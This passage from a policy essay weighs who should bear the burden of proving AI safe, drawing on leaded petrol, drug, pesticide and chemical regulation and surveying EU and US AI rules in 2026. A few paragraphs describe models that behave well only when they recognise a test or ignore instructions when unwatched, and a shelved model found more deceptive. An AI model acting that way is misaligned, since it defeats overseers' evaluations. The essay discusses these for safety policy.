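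The proposal also needs someone to decide what counts as obstruction. A developer that refuses to hand over private conversations might be hiding something or protecting its users. Meta said it was protecting users when employees accused it of suppressing research on children. Since only the developer can change its chatbot for millions of users, the panel would also need the legal power to order the trial.

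### How far the comparison with lead holds

Leaded petrol is an obvious example of the danger of waiting for proof, but it differs from AI in several ways, some of which support waiting and others acting sooner.

Everyone at the 1925 conference knew that lead was a poison, and they argued about the dose. There is no comparable fact about AI models in general, which helps those who want more evidence before costly rules. Tetraethyl lead was the same compound in 1976 as in 1926, so a good study stayed relevant for decades. Matias says that technology products change daily or weekly, that even a company's staff may not fully understand them, and that research can be out of date before it is finished. Such rapid change makes the Kehoe rule even worse for AI than it was for lead, because critics would have to start again with each new model. It also makes a reversed burden more expensive, because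 the developer would have to start again too. Lead stayed in the soil for generations, whereas a developer can withdraw a harmful model from its own servers in a day, although nobody can recall copies that the public has already downloaded.

Scientists eventually settled the dispute over lead because they could measure it in air, blood and teeth. No single measurement captures exposure to AI. The hours someone spends with a chatbot may help explain whether they become dependent on it, but not whether a hiring program rejects them unfairly or whether criminals use a model to attack their hospital. The amount of proof the law requires therefore has to differ from one harm to the next, rather than being set once for AI as a whole.

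The comparison with lead is weakest on who can do research. Kehoe's laboratory had almost no rivals for decades, whereas anyone can question a chatbot. Outsiders can reasonably bear the burden of proof for harms that such questioning reveals. But Patterson was able to break Kehoe's monopoly because lead had spread into the air, the oceans and the ice of Greenland, where he could measure it without Ethyl's cooperation. Outsiders have no similar way to study harms that only a developer's usage records would reveal, so for those harms the developer is in much the same position as Ethyl.

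Ethyl and its allies also denied the danger, while AI developers often warn about the dangers of AI. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, otherwise agrees with Casper and colleagues but concedes that this difference limits the comparison with tobacco. Hiscott mentions the same cynical explanation as Kayser-Bril, that the warnings serve the companies' own interests. Whatever the developers' motives, their warnings make it harder for them to insist on the Kehoe rule. Much of the new evidence in the California report came from the companies' own documents. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic added safeguards against weapons misuse to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic in effect took on the burden of proof by letting missing evidence count against its product. But when developers take on this burden voluntarily, they also choose which dangers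 it covers.

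## What happened when other industries had to prove safety first?

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to give the government evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. Legislators have since put similar burdens on the makers of pesticides, fuel additives and industrial chemicals, with mixed results. Requiring makers to show safety first can keep a dangerous product off the market before anyone has proved it dangerous. But the maker then pays for most of the evidence, so the rule produces more of the research most prone to sponsorship bias.

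| Rule | Who has to show what | Who pays for the studies | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | The company shows that the drug is safe and, since 1962, that it works | Mostly the company | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| EU pesticides | The company shows that the intended use does not harm people's health | Mostly the company | National regulators and the European Food Safety Authority |
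| EU chemicals (REACH) | The company supplies safety data before selling | The company | The European Chemicals Agency, for a sample of files |
| California's Proposition 65 | The state lists a chemical as harmful, and a business must then warn people or show that their exposure is low enough | The business, if it contests the warning | The courts |
| US fuel additives | The company shows that the additive won't damage emission controls, but the EPA has to show a danger to health | Mostly the company | The EPA |
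| US chemicals (1976) | The EPA shows that the chemical poses an unreasonable risk | Often nobody | The EPA |

### Drugs

Congress passed the 1938 law after an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. The law's most famous success was keeping thalidomide, a sedative that other companies were selling abroad, off the American market. When the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in 1960, Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, refused to approve it despite intense pressure from the company, because Merrell had supplied little clinical evidence and no adequate data on long-term toxicity. Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, so under the Kehoe rule she would have had to let the company sell it.

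Thousands of babies around the world were born with severe deformities after their mothers took thalidomide during pregnancy. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, where Merrell had given the unapproved drug to nearly 20,000 patients. Congress responded in 1962 by tightening control of clinical trials and requiring companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. It also ended a 1938 rule that let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. Companies now had to wait for the agency's approval.

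The FDA then applied the new standard to drugs already on sale, and judged about a third of those approved between 1938 and 1962 to be ineffective. By 1984, 22 years after the law passed, it had finished 98% of this review.

The best-known criticism of the 1962 law is that it delayed or prevented good drugs. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 chemically new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the size of the drug market and spending on doctors to estimate that companies would have introduced 41 a year without the law. He also estimated that the loss of useful drugs far outweighed the money patients saved on useless ones, and that the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on drugs.

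That prediction rests on only 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. *New Drug Approval*, a Cato Institute article, acknowledges that other countries saw a similar decline. But by Peltzman's figures, the United States went from introducing 13% more new drugs than Britain to introducing about half as many, so a worldwide decline is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Cato article also reports that by the late 1960s, drugs were coming into use abroad months or years before the FDA approved them.

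The law seems to have kept some good medicines from patients, not only useless ones. If a third of the 41.5 new drugs a year before the law were ineffective, about 28 were useful, compared with at most 16 a year afterwards. This comparison is rough because the FDA's review also covered new combinations of old drugs. Peltzman's estimate of the law's net cost leaves out any benefit from safer drugs, so it can't establish that the law did more harm than good.

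Some of the delay came from how the FDA worked rather than from who had the burden of proof. The FDA says the debate about delay died down after 1992, when companies began paying fees for its reviews and the agency promised to meet deadlines. Drug companies now help fund the reviews as well as the research. Regulators can also move faster when the benefit is large enough. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

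### Proving a negative

When companies must prove safety first, regulators usually ask for evidence that a measurable harm stays below a tolerable level, as they do with nuclear reactors. Opponents of this requirement often object that nobody can prove a product harmless, but regulators rarely demand proof of zero risk.

Suppose a regulator will tolerate a side effect in one patient in 1,000. If a company gives the drug to 3,000 patients and none has the side effect, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, because a rate of one in 1,000 would produce at least one case 95% of the time. For pesticides, laboratories give groups of rats different doses and look for the highest dose with no observed harm. Regulators then set a lower limit for people, commonly one-hundredth of that dose. Under California's Proposition 65, a business can avoid a cancer warning by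 showing that lifetime exposure would cause no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people.

These methods can prove safety only for the harms they measure. Testing on the 3,000 patients won't reveal a side effect that takes ten years to appear, and rats may be less sensitive than children. So the maker can meet a reversed burden of proof, but someone has to decide which harms the burden covers.

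### The additive that replaced lead

Ethyl, the company that sold leaded petrol, also made MMT, an anti-knock additive based on manganese. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so refiners turned to MMT in the 1970s, and by 1977 it was in about 40% of America's unleaded petrol. Congress suspected that MMT damaged converters too. That year Congress banned MMT and similar additives from unleaded petrol unless the maker could establish that they would not cause any emission control to fail.

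The EPA admitted that this burden, read literally, was "virtually impossible" to meet because no company could show that every car would pass. The agency instead accepted tests on fleets of cars and asked whether the additive made a statistically significant number of them fail (Edwards, 1995, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*).

Ethyl first applied for approval of MMT in 1978 and did not satisfy the EPA until November 1993. The EPA's own tests at one point contradicted Ethyl's, but Ethyl showed that the agency had used contaminated fuel. Then Ford produced data suggesting that MMT increased emissions far more than Ethyl had reported, and Ethyl answered with further tests. This is how a reversed burden of proof should work. Ethyl paid for most of the evidence, but a government laboratory and a company with a different interest in the result could both test the same product.

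By then the EPA was also worried about people's health. Manganese can damage the nervous system at high enough doses, and the agency's modelling suggested that some people would inhale amounts close to the level it considered safe. *Update on a Pharmacokinetic-Centric Alternative Tier II Program for MMT* gives that level as 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre of air. In July 1994 the EPA refused permission because it could neither establish nor rule out a health risk.

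In April 1995, the federal appeals court in Washington overturned the EPA's refusal. It held that the law allowed the agency to consider only the effect on emission controls when deciding whether to lift the ban. To restrict MMT on health grounds, the EPA had to use the provision it had used against lead, which requires the agency to show the danger. Ethyl therefore had to prove that MMT was safe for catalytic converters, but the public had to prove that it was unsafe for people. The court's reading of the law was reasonable, but this was an odd way for Congress to divide the burden.

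Ethyl and the EPA also disputed when Ethyl had to test MMT for health effects. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to issue rules on health testing within a year. Makers of new additives would have to finish the tests before selling them, but makers of additives already registered could keep selling during the tests. The EPA issued the rules in May 1994, nearly 16 years late, and argued that MMT was not registered for unleaded petrol. In October 1995 the court backdated the registration to November 1993, six months before the rules (Williams, 1995, *Ethyl Corporation v. Browner*). The court thought the tests might otherwise have kept MMT off the market for years or even decades.

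Ethyl's successor, Afton, has since completed the studies the EPA required. But in April 2026 the EPA still described the health risk as unresolved, and said it would study the results and might ask for more tests. Nobody has shown that MMT in petrol harms people at the permitted level. More than thirty years after the EPA said it could not tell whether it does, the additive is still legal because uncertainty about harm is not enough to keep it off the market, which leaves the public bearing any risk.

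### Industrial chemicals

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left a heavy burden of proof with the regulator, and asbestos is the standard example. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would fail.

Makers could also withhold evidence of harm. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes how DuPont toxicologists realised around 1961 that low doses of PFAS, chemicals now found in raincoats, food packaging and water, seemed to enlarge rats' livers. DuPont suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up.

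Congress reformed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The EPA now has to rule on the safety of a new chemical before a company can start making it, and can order tests without first showing that there may be a risk. But to restrict a chemical already on the market, the agency still has to show that it poses an unreasonable risk. It banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still imported, in 2024.

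A government can also weaken such a law without changing who bears the burden of proof. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes a proposed rule that would change how the EPA assesses chemicals under the Act. A maker's weak evidence of safety may be enough if regulators assume that a chemical is harmless below some dose, but may not be if they assume that risk rises steadily from a dose of zero.

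Under the EU's REACH regulation, which came into force in 2007, companies that make or import at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply data on its hazards before they can sell it. This gave regulators information on thousands of chemicals they had known little about. But audits by German government institutes found that roughly a third of the files they checked on high-volume chemicals did not meet the requirements, and companies could generally keep selling a chemical while they filled the gaps in its file. The European Chemicals Agency originally had to examine only 5% of files in detail, though the EU later raised this to 20%.

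California's voters approved a milder reversed burden in 1986 with Proposition 65. Once the state has listed a chemical as causing cancer or reproductive harm, a business has to warn people before exposing them to it, unless the business can show that the exposure is low enough. Private citizens can sue businesses that don't comply. Since a warning is cheaper than a study or a lawsuit, businesses put warnings on a huge range of products and buildings. One warning on a harmless product does little damage, but people learn to ignore warnings they see everywhere. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had failed to prove that the acrylamide in coffee posed no significant risk, and the state had to exempt coffee the following year.

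### When does it pay to gamble on a bad product?

Requiring companies to prove safety first should discourage them from applying to sell products they know to be bad. Whether it does depends on how much the evidence costs, how much approval is worth and how likely a bad product is to pass by luck. The economist Aleksey Tetenov analysed this in 2016, and *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea further.

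Suppose a company has a drug it knows to be worthless. It can pay *C* for a clinical trial, the drug has a probability *a* of passing by chance, and approval is worth *R*. The company's expected profit is *a* × *R* − *C*, so it gains nothing by gambling when

*a* ≤ *C* / *R*.

If the trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the regulator must keep *a* to 5% or less. If approval is worth $10 billion, the limit is 0.5%. A more profitable product therefore needs a stricter test, even if it would do no more harm than a less profitable one.

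Even when companies must test their drugs before selling them, many worthless drugs can be approved if approval is worth far more than a trial costs. In an example by Bates and colleagues, a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and worthless drugs pass 5% of the time. A company with a worthless drug can then expect to make an average of $40 million by running a trial. If companies test 20 worthless drugs for every good one, and good drugs pass 80% of the time, 56% of approved drugs will be worthless.

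Bates and colleagues also applied the calculation to three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming total trial costs of $50 million. The last column of the table shows that cost divided by the chance of passing.

| What the company needs | Chance that a worthless drug passes | Gambling pays if approval is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| Success in one trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | $10 billion |
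| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | $1 billion |

The traditional demand for two successful trials therefore deters gambling on almost any drug. The FDA has been moving away from that demand. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals most often rested on one study, and that industry sponsored a growing share of the studies. In February 2026 the agency's leaders made one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" the default, although Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out that the law had not required two trials since 1997. If the confirmatory evidence screened out nothing and an ineffective drug had a 2.5% chance of passing the trial, gambling would be profitable for any drug that would be worth more than $2 billion if approved. Preventing that would require good confirmatory evidence or a stricter threshold for the trial.

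Tetenov was less worried than Bates and colleagues, and concluded that even a 15% chance of passing would deter companies with an average drug. Their conclusions differ mostly because Bates and colleagues deliberately considered cheap trials and very profitable drugs.

The calculation assumes that the company knows its drug is worthless and cares only about expected profit. But companies are usually unsure whether their drug works, and an optimistic one may run a trial that a better-informed one would skip. Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. Insurers may refuse to pay for a drug with weak evidence, patients may sue, and a company that dislikes risk needs better odds before it will run a trial. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) shows that the quality of approved drugs depends on companies' attitude to risk as well as on the test.

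A more serious problem arises when a study tests for safety instead of effectiveness. In a trial of whether a drug works, the usual 5% threshold limits how often a worthless drug passes. In a study that looks for harm, the same threshold limits false alarms but not how often a harmful product passes. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the harm will miss it 20% of the time, and a smaller study costs less and misses it more often. A company can therefore raise *a* and lower *C* together by running a small study. To prevent this, the regulator has to set the study's size or demand proof that the risk is below a stated limit, as with the 3,000 patients.

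The cost of testing may deter AI developers even less than it deters drug companies. If testing a model costs $1 million and releasing it is worth $1 billion, the cost deters a developer from submitting a bad model only if that model has at most a 0.1% chance of passing. No current test of AI is likely to be that reliable. These figures are invented, but the ratio seems plausible for a major model. A regulator could instead make failure more expensive, for example with the refundable fee that Singh and colleagues proposed. If a bad model had a 5% chance of passing, a developer that forfeited a $52 million fee when it failed would no longer profit, on average, from submitting it.

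### The studies that regulators did not see

These calculations also assume that the regulator sees every study. If a company can hide its failures, it can repeat a test until its product passes. A worthless product with a 5% chance of passing each time has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Fourteen $50 million trials would cost $700 million, which could still be worthwhile for a $10 billion drug, and studies on rats are far cheaper.

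EU law has long required pesticide companies to tell regulators about every safety study they have done. Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, checked whether companies complied. They looked at studies of whether exposure in the womb and during nursing damages the brains of young rats. They found 35 that companies had submitted to the American EPA, on pesticides whose EU files they could also examine. Nine of the 35 (26%) were missing from the EU files, with no explanation.

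Three of the nine missing studies affected EU decisions once regulators obtained them. The study of abamectin, an insecticide, led to lower safe limits for people and restrictions on some uses. The ethoprophos study contributed to the decision not to renew approval, and the pymetrozine study contributed to a classification as a suspected reproductive hazard. Mie and Rudén judged that four more studies could affect safe limits or hazard classifications. One had no effect, and they had too little information to judge the last.

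Bayer had sponsored three of the missing studies and Syngenta another three. This does not prove that either company deliberately hid bad results. The company applying for renewal was sometimes not the one that had paid for the study, so a study could have gone missing when a product changed hands. Mie and Rudén also did not check whether the nine missing studies had worse results than the 26 that companies submitted, so their comparison doesn't show that the omissions were selective. The true share of missing studies could be higher, because their method could only find studies that companies had given to US regulators. One of the affiliations on the paper is a centre for organic farming, which has its own interest in the findings, but anyone can check the files.

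The paper also has evidence of bias in the studies themselves. In six cases, Mie and Rudén could compare the laboratory's conclusion with a regulator's reading of the same study. The regulator found harm at a lower dose in four and a more serious effect at the same dose in a fifth. Earlier studies of fenamidone, a fungicide, had found effects on brain weight in one strain of rat. The EPA asked for a new study in that strain, but Bayer submitted one in a different strain.

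Regulators could catch these problems only because they had the full reports, and in some cases only because another government had them first. If makers had been required to prove safety but allowed to submit just a summary, or to choose which studies to submit, regulators would have missed most of these problems.

Since March 2021, companies have had to notify the European Food Safety Authority of a new pesticide study by the time it starts, so that regulators can tell if a company later withholds it. The rule doesn't cover older studies, which will make up most of the evidence for years. Of the 318 conventional pesticides that the EU allowed when Mie and Rudén wrote, only four had received their first approval in the previous five years, and companies seldom repeat old studies when they apply for renewal.

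Mie and Rudén knew of no case in which an EU country had punished a pesticide company for withholding a study. In the United States, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in 2012 to failing to give the FDA safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia, and paid a criminal fine of about $243 million. Even a fine of that size may not deter a company that expects not to be caught. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected fine is about $24 million, which could be less than a profitable pesticide earns in a year. If a register of studies raised that chance to 90%, it would deter withholding as much as making the fine nine times larger.

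## Which AI rules already put the burden on developers?

No law in the European Union or the United States requires AI developers to prove that a general-purpose model is safe before releasing it, the way drug companies must for a new drug. Scholars and campaigners have proposed rules that would. The laws passed so far mostly require developers to disclose how they handle risk. However, under the EU's new law on defective products, a developer can lose much of its case by withholding evidence.

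### Proving that a risk is small enough

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that a regulator list the serious risks from advanced AI and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. A developer would then have to show that its activities keep each risk below its limit. Pointing out that nobody had found a danger would not be enough. Their example limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for losing control of an AI system, and 1 in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination.

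The numbers are only illustrations, and a regulator would still have to settle many questions, such as whether a limit applies to each model or to the whole industry. If 50 models each carried a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the total yearly risk would be about 1 in 2,000.

A developer could offer evidence about a model's outputs, its internal workings, how it was trained, and how well the company handles security and emergencies. Outputs alone are weak evidence, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest testing the tools that developers use to look inside models. In this test, someone trains two models that give identical answers to a set of questions. One follows its instructions, while the other ignores them whenever it infers that the evaluator is inattentive. The developer has to tell the models apart by examining their internal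 workings.

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on models' internal mechanisms that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. Such research has since become more useful. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's tools for reading a model's internal activity were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

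### A safety case in outline

A developer could present all this as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument divides one overall claim into smaller claims that someone can check. The short example below uses invented numbers.

The overall claim is that offering the model on the company's website for a year raises the chance of a biological attack by no more than 1 in 100,000.

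1. At most 100 people a year will try to use the model for such an attack. (Evidence: account records and intelligence assessments.)
2. The safeguards stop at least 99.9% of them. (Evidence: attempts by hired experts to get past the safeguards.)
3. Anyone who gets through has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack they could not otherwise have managed. (Evidence: trials comparing novices with and without the model.)
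4. Nobody can steal the model and remove the safeguards. (Evidence: a security audit.)

If all four claims are true, the risk is at most 100 × 0.001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100,000. The developer could support the second claim with 3,000 failed attempts in a row, the same number as in the earlier example of a drug's side effect. This evidence is weaker than a drug trial's because an attacker may invent a trick that no tester thought of, while patients in a trial can resemble future patients. The first claim, about the number of attackers, is weaker still. A reviewer could see which number to dispute, and one who expected 1,000 attackers would put the risk at 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit.

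A safety case moves the burden of proof to the developer when somebody else can reject it and thereby keep the model off the market. Writing one is not enough, because the company could approve it itself.

### Licences and bans

Under a licensing system, a developer must apply for permission to train or release a model, and the regulator can refuse if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. China already has a similar system for public chatbots. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of services that could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a technical standard published the following year, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. These thresholds make the burden measurable, but much of the test is about compliance with censorship.

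The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* goes much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks) until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Anyone who wanted to build it would carry the burden of proof, and the standard would be far higher than "more likely than not". The statement does not specify who would determine that a consensus existed.

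A few determined sceptics might block a consensus indefinitely, and a consensus can also be wrong. In January 1926 the US Surgeon General's committee of experts reported that there were then no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. Agreement among the relevant scientists is weaker evidence than it looks if developers employ or fund many of them.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would go further and permanently ban superintelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The ban isn't really a burden of proof, because no evidence would allow developers to build superintelligence. They could only ask Congress to change the law.

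### The law in December 2026

The table covers the main European and American rules.

| Rule | What the developer must show | To whom | Standard | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Relevant evidence it holds, then its answer to any presumption against it | A civil court | Varies by country | The court may presume a defect, causation or both |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | That it has tested the model and assessed and reduced serious risks | The European Commission | Testing that reflects the state of the art | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of the model |
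| California's SB 53 | That it has published a safety framework and follows it | The public and state officials | Largely the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public and a state office | Largely the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
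| US pre-release testing framework | Unpublished | Federal agencies | Partly classified | Officially nothing |

### When a European court may presume a defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and AI companies as manufacturers. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or the public is entitled to expect.

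The user who claims that a chatbot made an illness worse first has to give the court enough facts to make her claim plausible, perhaps medical records and some saved conversations. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs and test results, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The court also presumes this if she shows that the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

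She still has to connect the defect to her illness. The court presumes this link if her illness is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. But according to the preamble to the European Union's directive, courts should decide what is typical mainly from similar cases, which don't exist for a new kind of harm.

If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a user to prove her case even after disclosure, the directive only requires her to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The court must then presume them. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. Suppose the courts in her country normally require 90% certainty, and her evidence makes the causal link 60% likely. She would lose under the normal standard but probably win under this rule, unless the developer rebutted the presumption.

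The preamble says this helps claimants "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". That is technically correct, because claimants still have to show something before any presumption applies. But developers now have a duty to produce evidence, and the standard of proof is lower in the cases where claimants are most at a disadvantage. Claimants need only a plausible claim to request the developer's files, which should ease the "Catch-22" that Cen and colleagues found in American courts.

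The directive has large gaps. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files, but discrimination and breaches of privacy are not by themselves grounds for a claim. A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped with some of these, since its definition of the duty of care included protecting fundamental rights. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU abandoned that proposal in early 2025.

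Developers can also avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company can't defend itself by saying it didn't know. This defence matters for research funding because if nobody has studied a harm, the knowledge needed to discover it may not exist. Under this rule, Ethyl could have defended itself in 1950 by citing a scientific literature that its own laboratory had largely written. EU countries may remove the defence for particular types of product if they can justify doing so, and chatbots seem a good candidate.

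### Duties to assess and disclose

The EU AI Act applies before anyone is injured. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission will reject an unsubstantiated argument. So the developer bears the burden of proving that the stricter rules should not apply to its model.

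The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers don't have to prove to the European Commission that a model is safe before they sell it, because they don't need its approval for a release. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, also promise to explain before release why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, but they set the criteria for acceptable risk themselves.

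Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict or withdraw a model where necessary. The American regulator was in a similar position on leaded petrol after 1976. It still had to justify acting, but no longer had to prove actual harm.

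California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, report on each new model before or when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law shifts the burden of proof in one type of dispute. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

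New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act much closer to California's law.

American courts can also ask whether a developer took reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues argue that this gives voluntary standards some legal force. In their example, a court in 1932 held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio. Few tugs carried one then, but the court reasoned that a radio cost much less than the cargo. A developer that ignored a cheap and well-known safeguard could lose a lawsuit for the same reason. But the injured person would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, without the help that Europeans will get.

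### Licensing in practice

President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary programme. Government agencies develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

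Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Adam Conner, the think tank's vice president for technology policy, makes the same case in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) and points out that the framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

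They seem right that a developer can no longer safely assume it may release such a model without the government's consent. But this burden of proof is strange because outsiders don't know what a developer has to show or how strong the evidence must be, and the known test covers only cyberattacks. A drug company, by contrast, knows what evidence the FDA wants and can appeal a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing and suggests that the administration's feud with Anthropic was the real motive. The Center for American Progress says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to require published rules and let companies challenge restrictions in court.

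### Bills in Congress

Senators negotiated a more formal system in September 2026. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). The government could also block certain models, and developers could challenge a block in federal court.

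The Senate draft would put some burden on developers, but only to show that they had been careful, which is easier than showing that a model is safe. The reports leave open who would have to persuade the court after the government blocked a model, and that could matter more than the duty to be careful. The senators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and their draft would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

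Other bills are narrower. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). That ability is easier to demonstrate than safety in general. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

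### Standards that companies set for themselves

A developer can also take on the burden voluntarily. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

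This is good evidence that a voluntary standard can stop a commercially important release. However, OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and it could have decided otherwise. Customers also dislike a model that deceives them, so the case is weak evidence of what a company would do with a profitable model that harmed other people.

SB 53 makes such standards somewhat more binding because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine is also only 0.1% of the value of a release worth $1 billion.

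### Objections to a stricter burden

Critics of a reversed burden can fairly object that there is no agreed measure of AI safety, so a regulator could demand whatever it liked. The objection is strong against a general duty to prove a model "safe", but weaker against a duty tied to a particular danger. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order lays the groundwork for a workable mandatory system, because it calls for a government test of when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Such a test measures what a model can do, not whether its safeguards will hold, but it could determine which developers have to submit a safety case and for which danger.

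Another worry is that only large companies can afford to prove safety. A $5 million safety case would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 25% at one with $20 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California largely does, and Wasil and colleagues intend their proposal only for advanced, high-risk systems. But an exempt small developer might build something dangerous, a concern Newsom raised about SB 1047. A rule based on a model's capabilities would cover such a system, and public money could pay for part of the testing.

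Delays have been short so far. OpenAI waited 12 days to release GPT-5.6 more widely, and Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. A full safety case would probably take longer, and users would lose far more from a year's wait in AI than in most industries because models improve so quickly. Releasing models in stages is part of the solution. Under the June order, hospitals, banks and utilities can get early access to covered models to fix weaknesses in their software before attackers have the same tools.

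Strict rules may also drive development abroad. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releases could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. The usual reply is that a rule can apply to sales, wherever the developer is based. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a person injured by a product made outside the EU can also claim against the manufacturer's importer or authorised representative. This works for companies that want European customers, but much less well for a model that anyone can download, and the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A ban on developing superintelligence would be even harder for one country to enforce, because a developer could do the dangerous work elsewhere without selling anything.

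## Can research be paid for by industry without being steered by it?

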